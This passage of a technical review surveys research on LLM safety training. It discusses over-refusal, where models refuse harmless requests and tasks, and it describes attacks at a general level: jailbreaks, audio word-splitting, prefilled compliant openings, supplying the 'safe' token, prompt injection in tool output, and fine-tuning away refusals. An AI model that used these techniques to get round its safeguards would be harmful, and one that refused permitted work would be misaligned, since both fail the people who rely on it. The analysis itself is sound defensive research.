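The merged model uses $\alpha = 0.4$, so it keeps 40 per cent of the change from safety training and 60 per cent of the change from conversation training. If a weight starts at 0.50, rises to 0.60 in the safe model and falls to 0.45 in the chat model, its merged value is 0.51.

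The merged model had an ASR of 0.3 per cent on text prompts and 0.7 per cent on image prompts, and scored 61.6 per cent on image tasks. It was as safe as the VLGuard model and about 19 points more accurate. Averaging the two trained models requires no further training.

The benefit may come mostly from scaling back an excessive safety update. Replacing the chat model with the adapted Tülu 2 gave the same accuracy and nearly the same safety, which suggests that the choice of model to merge with the safe model matters little. Lee and colleagues could have tested this explanation by merging the safe model with $\theta_0$. They also chose $\alpha$ using the same benchmarks they report results on, so a team should choose its own value using separate prompts.

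Vicuna gained less from merging. Its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 92.8 to 31.1 per cent, but the merged model scored only 49.4 per cent on image tasks, compared with 61.1 per cent before safety training.

### Safety training on text alone, tested on images and speech

Image-text safety data takes extra work to build, and a model that also accepts speech would need another dataset. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely, on text alone. They argued that a multimodal model eventually maps every input into the language model's representation space, so a change made there should also cover images. The poor result from DPO on text pairs counts against this idea, but later work with a different model is more favourable.

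In *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni on text alone, although the model also accepts images and audio. They used 6,200 harmful questions with refusals and 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions with answers. They compared plain SFT with their own method, CASA, using LoRA on four A100 GPUs.

CASA makes the model classify each request before answering it:

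1. The model reads the request, and a small attention module compares its internal states with a stored representation of a sentence warning of a malicious query in the question, audio or image.
2. The module produces a score $v$, which training pushes towards 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones.
3. The first output token has to be either "safe" or "unsafe". During training, the score for "unsafe" is multiplied by $v$ and the score for "safe" by $1-v$. When the finished model runs, $v$ and $1-v$ replace those scores altogether.
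4. The model writes an answer or a refusal that follows from this token.

With $c$ for the safety token, the probability of an answer $y$ becomes

$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i}).$$

The table gives the ASR for the released models, plain SFT and CASA.

| Test | 3B: released (%) | 3B: SFT (%) | 3B: CASA (%) | 7B: released (%) | 7B: SFT (%) | 7B: CASA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
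| Text jailbreaks | 42.3 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JailBreakV-28K, images | 36.8 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, images | 37.9 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Harmful question in speech | 16.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful word spelled out in speech | 81.3 | 71.0 | 2.3 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 1.1 |

Plain SFT on text carried over surprisingly well, performing about as well as CASA on MM-SafetyBench. The paper's main table obscures this for the 3B model by listing SFT's attack success rate as 14.9 per cent, which matches the hardest of three image attacks. The average in the appendix is 7.6 per cent.

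SFT also prevented nearly all failures on spoken questions, but it failed when the attacker split the request by leaving a word out of the written question and spelling it in the audio. The disguise caused this failure more than the use of speech did, and CASA handled these split requests much better.

The attention module accounts for most of CASA's advantage. Without it, the 3B model's attack success rate on the spelling attack was 61.9 per cent. On MM-SafetyBench it was 26.8 per cent, worse than with plain supervised fine-tuning.

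Kumar and colleagues claim an average cut in attack success rate of more than 97 per cent, but this figure depends on adding an instruction to check whether each question is harmful. Without that instruction, the average cut across their four main tests is about 90 per cent for the 3B model and 93 per cent for the 7B.

It isn't clear why text-only training worked so much better here than in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Omni may connect images and text more closely than an adapted Tülu 2 does, and the two groups also used different safety data and judges. A team should test its own model on images before paying for image-text data.

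The effect on harmless requests is uncertain. Human raters usually rated CASA's answers as good as or better than the released model's, and its MME scores rose. But these evaluations used ordinary instructions and image questions, which don't test over-refusal. The safest models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which were also trained on Alpaca, were over-cautious.

CASA also resisted every prefilled opening that Kumar and colleagues tried, such as "Sure! Here is how you do it," but none of these openings included the "safe" token, which anyone running the weights could supply.

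### From refusing an answer to withholding an action

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and use the results to choose its next step. Safety training on chat teaches a model to write a refusal, but an agent can write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, giving them a single tool that fetched web pages. Each of the 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6 per cent of the time.

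Withholding the call doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model can answer from memory. The total rate of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call}).$$

Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls led to a harmful answer. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5 per cent of the requests it handled without a call. Overall, it answered about 67 per cent of harmful requests harmfully (0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645), so counting only harmful calls would make Mistral look very safe.

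Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. Harmful tool calls fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo. All three models still used the tool for at least 94.9 per cent of harmless requests. Refusal learned in chat can therefore carry over to actions, at least in part.

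The other four runs were less successful. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 80.7 per cent of harmless requests. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling it for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated tool-call tokens. The training may have weakened tool use because even its harmless examples contained no tool calls. If so, adding some legitimate ones would be an easy fix to try. Each model was trained only once, and fetching a page is much less dangerous than sending money or deleting files.

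*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tests a wider range of actions, with 2,304 prompts across four high-stakes domains and 20 forbidden actions. It counts only cases where the model refused the same request in chat, so a model that rarely refuses can't distort the result. It also finds that refusal in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls.

### Training agents on whole tasks

Some risks never appear in a chat request. One is prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that CAISI used in its hijacking tests. An agent that encounters a hidden instruction during a harmless task has to ignore it and, ideally, finish the task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents for such cases with a method called MOSAIC.

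At each step, the agent writes a plan and can add an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a refusal tool that ends the task. The training data, Agent-SafetyBench, has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The tasks include harmful ones, harmless ones, ones that the agent can do safely or unsafely, and injections.

Training uses GRPO with four attempts at each task. A judge model compares every pair of attempts, and each attempt earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose one attempt refuses an injected instruction immediately, a second follows it for a while before stopping, and two carry it out fully. Their scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which give advantages of about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. A safe-or-unsafe label might treat the last three alike. With comparisons, GRPO can also learn from four unsafe attempts, provided some are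 worse than others.

The total reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long outputs. Agarwal and colleagues trained three open-weight models on machines with four A100 GPUs and tested them on tasks from other benchmarks.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, before | after | Qwen3 4B Thinking, before | after | Phi-4, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks (0–1) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
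| Harmful tasks refused (%) | 74 | 87 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 88 |
| Harmless tasks refused (%) | 13 | 15 | 13 | 23 | 43 | 19 |
| Injection in the user's prompt, ASR (%) | 55 | 42 | 46 | 29 | 19 | 28 |
| Injection in tool output, ASR (%) | 40 | 33 | 46 | 43 | 28 | 39 |
| Harmless tasks completed (%) | 90 | 84 | 44 | 85 | 78 | 91 |

Before MOSAIC training, the models already refused most openly harmful tasks, so their chat training had probably carried over to some extent. They were much weaker against injections. MOSAIC training helped, but injections in tool output still succeeded at least a third of the time on every model.

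Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks fell by more than half, but its harm score and both injection rates rose. Agarwal and colleagues fairly describe this as correcting an over-cautious model, but a developer that mainly wants protection from injections would be better off with the original Phi-4.

Pairwise comparisons helped. When Agarwal and colleagues scored each attempt separately instead, Qwen2.5's harm score was 0.14 and its ASR for injections in the prompt was 51 per cent. Removing the explicit safety check cut Qwen2.5's refusals of harmful tasks from 87 to 59 per cent. The check can't explain Qwen3's gains, because Qwen3 used it on only 0.1 per cent of turns after training.

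These experiments don't show how much agent data a team needs, because none of them compares written refusals, tool-use examples and a mixture of the two on the same budget. Nawal and colleagues recommend that comparison for future work.

Later training for helpfulness may reduce agents' safety less than Olmo 3's DPO stage would suggest. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in ToolEmu, where one language model simulates the tools and another scores safety and helpfulness separately. The models kept 84 per cent of their gains from safety training after further training for helpfulness alone.

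## Fine-tuning after release: six objectives compared, and AntiDote

The agents in ToolEmu kept most of their safety gains through later training, but the researchers chose what that training rewarded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, on any data and with any loss function.

Most people who fine-tune a released model don't want it to be unsafe. A law firm might adapt a model to its contracts and lose some of the refusals as a side effect. Other people remove the refusals on purpose. The law firm will use a safer training method if it is cheap and doesn't make the model worse at contracts. Someone who wants harmful answers won't use it, so protection against deliberate removal has to be in the weights before release.

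### Six ways to fine-tune on harmless data

Lu and colleagues found that a small OLMo 2 model refused less after training on arithmetic. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training objective affects how vulnerable a model becomes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and answers about cybersecurity. They used training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens and repeated parts of the experiment on four Gemma and Qwen models.

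Three of the six objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The other three modify SFT:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, such as one for "safe", in front of the prompt, both in training and in use.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour, such as faulty logic, to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will connect the behaviour with the request and avoid it otherwise.
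- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises drift from the original model, as RLHF does.

Vennemeyer and colleagues attacked the trained models with five fixed jailbreaks, including DAN, role play and translation into Zulu. They report that models trained with the different objectives were about equally vulnerable up to 50,000 tokens, but that from 200,000 onwards SFT and DPO made them most vulnerable, while ORPO and KL regularisation limited the increase. The table gives the Llama model's ASR for each dataset, averaged over all five attacks and all budgets.

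| Objective | GSM8K (%) | Engineering (%) | Legal (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

These averages don't fit the headline well. On GSM8K, KL regularisation had the highest ASR, and its 95 per cent interval doesn't overlap with SFT's. SFT did better there than every other objective except ORPO. On the other three datasets, the best and worst objectives are at most 1.6 points apart, and every interval extends at least 1.7 points either way.

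An average over budgets could hide a gap that appears only at the largest budgets. The chart that shows such a gap most clearly covers only one jailbreak, DAN. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7 per cent and inoculation prompting 9.3. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5 for inoculation prompting. Few people fine-tuning a model on mathematics would accept a 13.5-point loss of accuracy to lower ASR by 0.6 points.

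The comparison also does not fully control for training data. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed, but DPO and ORPO need a rejected answer for each prompt, and some of those answers were unsafe. Models trained with DPO or ORPO therefore received some safety training that models trained with plain SFT did not. This may have helped ORPO on GSM8K, although DPO had the same advantage and did no better than SFT.

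Three of the printed losses differ from the standard forms. The DPO loss omits the reference model. In the earlier example of the partner's messages, where the refusal starts at −24 and the instructions at −20, standard DPO begins with a loss of 0.693, but the printed version begins at $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times (-4)) = 0.913$. The ORPO loss compares log-probabilities, whereas the standard one compares log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The KL loss subtracts the penalty instead of adding it, so minimising the loss would reward the model for moving away from the original. These may be misprints, and the experiments may have used standard code. Even then, the KL penalty's weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to protect the refusals.

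KL regularisation did better on a different measure. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how strongly the models endorsed narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian traits. After training on 400,000 or more tokens of mathematics, the SFT, DPO and inoculation-prompted models endorsed these traits more than before, while the ORPO and KL models showed no significant change.

On this evidence, switching objectives does not reliably preserve refusals. The experiment didn't test over-refusal, and its largest budget is tiny compared with the 1.86 billion tokens in the Apertus run.

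### Regenerating the developer's safety data

A more direct remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. The developer's own examples would presumably suit the model best, but few developers publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute:

1. The user prompts the released model to write safety-related questions on chosen topics.
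2. Filters remove questions that are trivial, garbled, repeated or off the topic.
3. The model answers the remaining questions, and a guardrail model flags unsafe answers.
4. The pipeline revises the unsafe answers into safe ones.
5. The user fine-tunes on a mixture with 10 per cent safety examples. Where there are enough, half of these are questions that the model first answered unsafely.

The theory behind it treats the original safety data as a distribution $p$ over prompts $x$ and answers $y$, and the regenerated data as a distribution $q$. Fang and colleagues split the mismatch between them into two parts:

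$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first part measures how far the regenerated prompts differ from the original ones. The second measures how far the released model $\pi_\theta$'s answers differ from the original answers. The researchers expect the second part to be small because the developer trained the model to reproduce those answers.

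They fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average share of answers that a guardrail model flagged as harmful across four sets of safety prompts. Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets.

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Mistral (%) |
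|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Developer's own | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP did as well as the developer's own data on OLMo 2, the only one of the four models whose training data are public. That is a weak test, because OLMo 2 became only slightly less safe when fine-tuned without any safety data. The Llama result is more impressive. Training on GSM8K alone raised Llama's rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 10.5 to 22.9 per cent, and with GR-SAP the rate fell below 1 per cent.

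The regenerated data alone accounted for little of this gain. When Fang and colleagues used Llama's questions and answers without filtering or revising them, the model's average harmful rate was 5.91 per cent, hardly better than with no safety data. The rate was 4.99 per cent when they dropped the unsafe answers and 0.58 per cent when they revised them. For Llama, GR-SAP therefore works mostly as new safety training on the model's own failures, much like the mining by Gupta and colleagues, and little of the gain comes from recovering the original data.

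The revised answers may also cause over-refusal, which the tests didn't measure. In one of the paper's "unsafe" answers, Llama agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. The method teaches the model to refuse such requests, and many users would consider that a mistake.

Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and from 56.9 to 52.7 per cent on medical questions. Aegis reduced Mistral's accuracy less on both tests and made it slightly safer.

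Using BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than using no safety data, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Anyone who adds a public dataset as a precaution should read some of it first and test the model afterwards.

More safety data didn't always help either. After training on GSM8K, raising the share of safety data from 10 to 30 per cent brought Llama's harmful rate on WildJailbreak back up from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise. Alternatively, the pipeline may have run out of revised answers, because unsafe answers typically made up less than 10 per cent of the generated set. A larger sample may therefore have contained mostly answers that were safe from the start, which do little for Llama.

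### A penalty that depends on the data

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, return to the KL penalty but vary its strength. A critic gives each training batch a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s.$$

For a batch with no apparent risk, the task has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty 0.1. For a plainly harmful batch, the weights are reversed, so the model learns little from it. The critic can be a judge model or a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after the prompt. The judge made training 17.5 per cent slower, while the classifier added no measurable time. Both versions doubled peak memory because they kept a reference model. A team could avoid most of the extra memory use with LoRA, as with DPO.

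Goel and colleagues first fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary SFT raised the ASR to at least 96 per cent on every model, while adaptive regularisation kept it between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent. A fixed penalty weight of 0.9 gave nearly identical results on the two models where they tried it (9.3 and 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.1 and 6.7), so the experiment doesn't show that adapting the penalty helps.

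Adapting the penalty should matter more when the data are mixed. When 1 to 9 per cent of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary Alpaca instructions, ASRs were 63 to 95 per cent with SFT and 1 to 9 per cent with adaptive regularisation. Win rates on ordinary instructions were usually a few points lower with adaptive regularisation than with SFT. The method would help users who train on scraped or customer-supplied text and can't check all of it.

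The GSM8K results matter more for the law firm because its data are harmless. The table compares adaptive regularisation with SFT and with the loss from Qi and colleagues that protects the opening tokens. The first ASR column shows results on the same safety benchmark before any fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR: SFT (%) | ASR: opening tokens protected (%) | ASR: adaptive (%) | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K: SFT (%) | GSM8K: adaptive (%) |
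|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 29.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 | 86.7 | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 72.6 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 89.2 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Adaptive regularisation had the lowest ASR of the three on every model, but Phi's ASR was still 19.0 per cent after training on mathematics, compared with 1.7 per cent after training on purely harmful data. This is probably because the critic detects no harm in mathematics problems and sets the penalty near its minimum, which is too weak to stop refusal from eroding much as it does under SFT.

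Four of the five models also got worse at GSM8K after fine-tuning on GSM8K, whichever method Goel and colleagues used. Their developers had probably already trained them on better mathematical data. For these four models, keeping the released version would be best for both safety and mathematics. Users would benefit from checking whether fine-tuning improves performance on their task before choosing a method to make fine-tuning safer.

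### AntiDote: training against changes to the weights

To guard against deliberate removal, developers have tried to train models whose safety survives other people's training, a property known as tamper resistance. The problem has the same nested form as adversarial training against prompts, but the attack changes the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{A}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta) \le \epsilon.$$

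Here $A$ is any change an attacker could make by fine-tuning, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the altered model gives harmful answers higher probability than safe ones, and the condition on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ keeps the model useful. Solving this exactly would require running a complete fine-tuning attack at every training step. TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulates shorter attacks during training but is still slow.

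Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated attack with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads the defended model's activations on a harmful prompt and proposes a low-rank change to its weights, in the same form as a LoRA correction. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the defended model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to propose more damaging changes. In the other, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defended model learns to prefer the safe answer $y_s$ to the harmful answer $y_h$ with the change in place. The loss for the defended model is

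$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_s\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered model. If the proposed change leaves the refusal with a log-probability of −30 and the harmful answer with −26, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-4) = 4.02$. If the defended model learns weights for which the values are −24 and −27 under the same change, it falls to 0.05.

After removing the harmful change, the same phase also trains the model on ordinary instructions with a KL penalty. Removing the change first protects the model's usefulness. When Sanyal and colleagues left it in place during this training, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B fell from 95.3 to 90.2 per cent.

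The hypernetwork also needs the activations as input. A version that received only a fixed representation of the prompt left Llama 3.2 3B with a harmful score of 33.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the full method. The higher score is about the same as with no defence, probably because the proposed changes no longer adapted as the model trained.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that were 20 per cent harmful, then measured its share of unsafe answers to harmful instructions and its accuracy on harmless tasks. The table shows both measures averaged over the ten models, and its last two columns give the time and memory needed to apply each defence to Qwen2.5 7B. RepNoise and Booster are other defences that developers apply before release.

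| Defence | Harmful answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 38.6 | 91.6 | 0.36 | 49.3 |
| RepNoise | 37.9 | 92.2 | 3.56 | 68.9 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 91.6 | 3.15 | 65.5 |
| Booster | 9.6 | 92.3 | 1.86 | 57.9 |
| AntiDote | 7.4 | 92.7 | 1.97 | 51.2 |

AntiDote reduced harmful answers by about four fifths compared with ordinary SFT and took a little under two thirds of TAR's time. Sanyal and colleagues used three A6000 GPUs, so defending the 7-billion-parameter model took at most about six GPU-hours, or \$12 at \$2 per GPU-hour. AntiDote's lead over Booster is small, and Booster was slightly better on Aya Expanse 8B. Booster also led to fewer harmful answers when the harmless part of the data was GSM8K (6.5 per cent, compared with 8.8 for AntiDote).

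The loss of capability looks negligible, but the test measures accuracy after the user has fine-tuned the model on the task, so a defence could damage the model and still score well if that fine-tuning repaired the damage. Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 kinds of attack on the defended models, most of them through prompts. AntiDote had low harmful scores on the great majority, though Booster and TAR did slightly better when the attack hid the request in a hypothetical or among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues don't report refusals of harmless prompts.

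### How far to trust a tamper-resistant model

Some of AntiDote's published figures conflict. With 20 per cent harmful data, its harmful score on Qwen2.5 7B is 6.9 per cent in one table and 20.1 in another. Booster's score is 9.1 in the first table and 24.9 in the second, so AntiDote still beats Booster in both, but its level of protection is uncertain. The full method's score on Gemma 3 27B is 9.8, 9.9 or 5.1, depending on the table.

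The second Qwen table also shows that protection declines as the share of harmful data rises. AntiDote's harmful score was 4.5 per cent with 5 per cent harmful data, 13.7 per cent with 15 per cent and 20.1 per cent with 20 per cent. The score was still rising at 20 per cent, the highest share in the series. Goel and colleagues experimented with purely harmful data, which is closer to what a determined attacker might use, but AntiDote's results don't cover that case.

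Earlier defences have done poorly when other people tested them. Goel and colleagues tested Vaccine, which perturbs a model's internal representations during safety training so that later fine-tuning disturbs them less. After training on harmful examples, models with Vaccine had ASRs of 86 to 89 per cent, not much below the 96 or 97 per cent for models without it. In Sanyal and colleagues' tests, Vaccine averaged 32.2 per cent harmful answers and RepNoise was practically useless. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to make the older ones perform as well as possible. But in a separate 2024 study of TAR and RepNoise, Qi and colleagues also concluded that small changes to a test can make such defences look far more durable than they are. AntiDote's figures come from its own developers, and an outside team might well get worse ones.

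All ten models in the AntiDote experiments were already public. If a small team hardens Llama 3.1 8B and publishes the result, an attacker can download Meta's original instead. Tamper resistance is therefore useful mainly to a developer releasing a new model, or to a team that has added a dangerous capability to an existing one.

### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least find out what a tampered version of its model could do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing the released version's refusals is not enough, because attackers can change the model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but not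 build such a model from scratch. They trained private versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Removing the refusals was relatively easy. Refusal of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, so a refusal test would have rated it completely safe on them. The modified model scored above human experts on the same questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

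Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with two things, one of which was OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by a point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3.

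Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The modified gpt-oss was usually the most capable in biology, but mostly by small margins. They hadn't modified the other models, so the real margins were probably even smaller.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model had not reached "High" in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release.

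The company that wanted to release the model also designed the tests and set the threshold. The result is also valid only for the training methods of 2025. If someone finds a better way to retrain the model, OpenAI can't withdraw the weights or add a safeguard to copies people have already downloaded.

A small team can't spend millions of dollars on such a study, but it can make the second comparison. If the team has only added refusals to a public model, then at worst an attacker who removes them gets roughly the model that was already available. A team that has trained the model on specialist biology or hacking tasks has a reason to measure what the model can do without refusals before publishing anything.

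### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, which is why gpt-oss could answer the biology questions as soon as it stopped refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material, and argues that this gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, rather than just remove its refusals.

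How thoroughly the developer filters probably matters a lot. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose developers had not reduced those datasets, after training both in the same way not to refuse requests. The two models scored about the same on biology tests, as they did on general tests, so halving the data had no visible effect.

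Filtering is suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do little against harassment or fraud, which mostly require ordinary writing ability. It also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt or found with a web browser, which is why Wallace and colleagues gave their modified biology model a browser.

Small teams face the same obstacle with filtering as with the safety text that Lu and colleagues added at the end of pretraining. Filtering has to happen before the model learns the material, so a team that starts from a downloaded base model is too late to do it. Its best option is to choose a base model whose developer has already filtered the data, which the team can verify only if the pretraining data are public.
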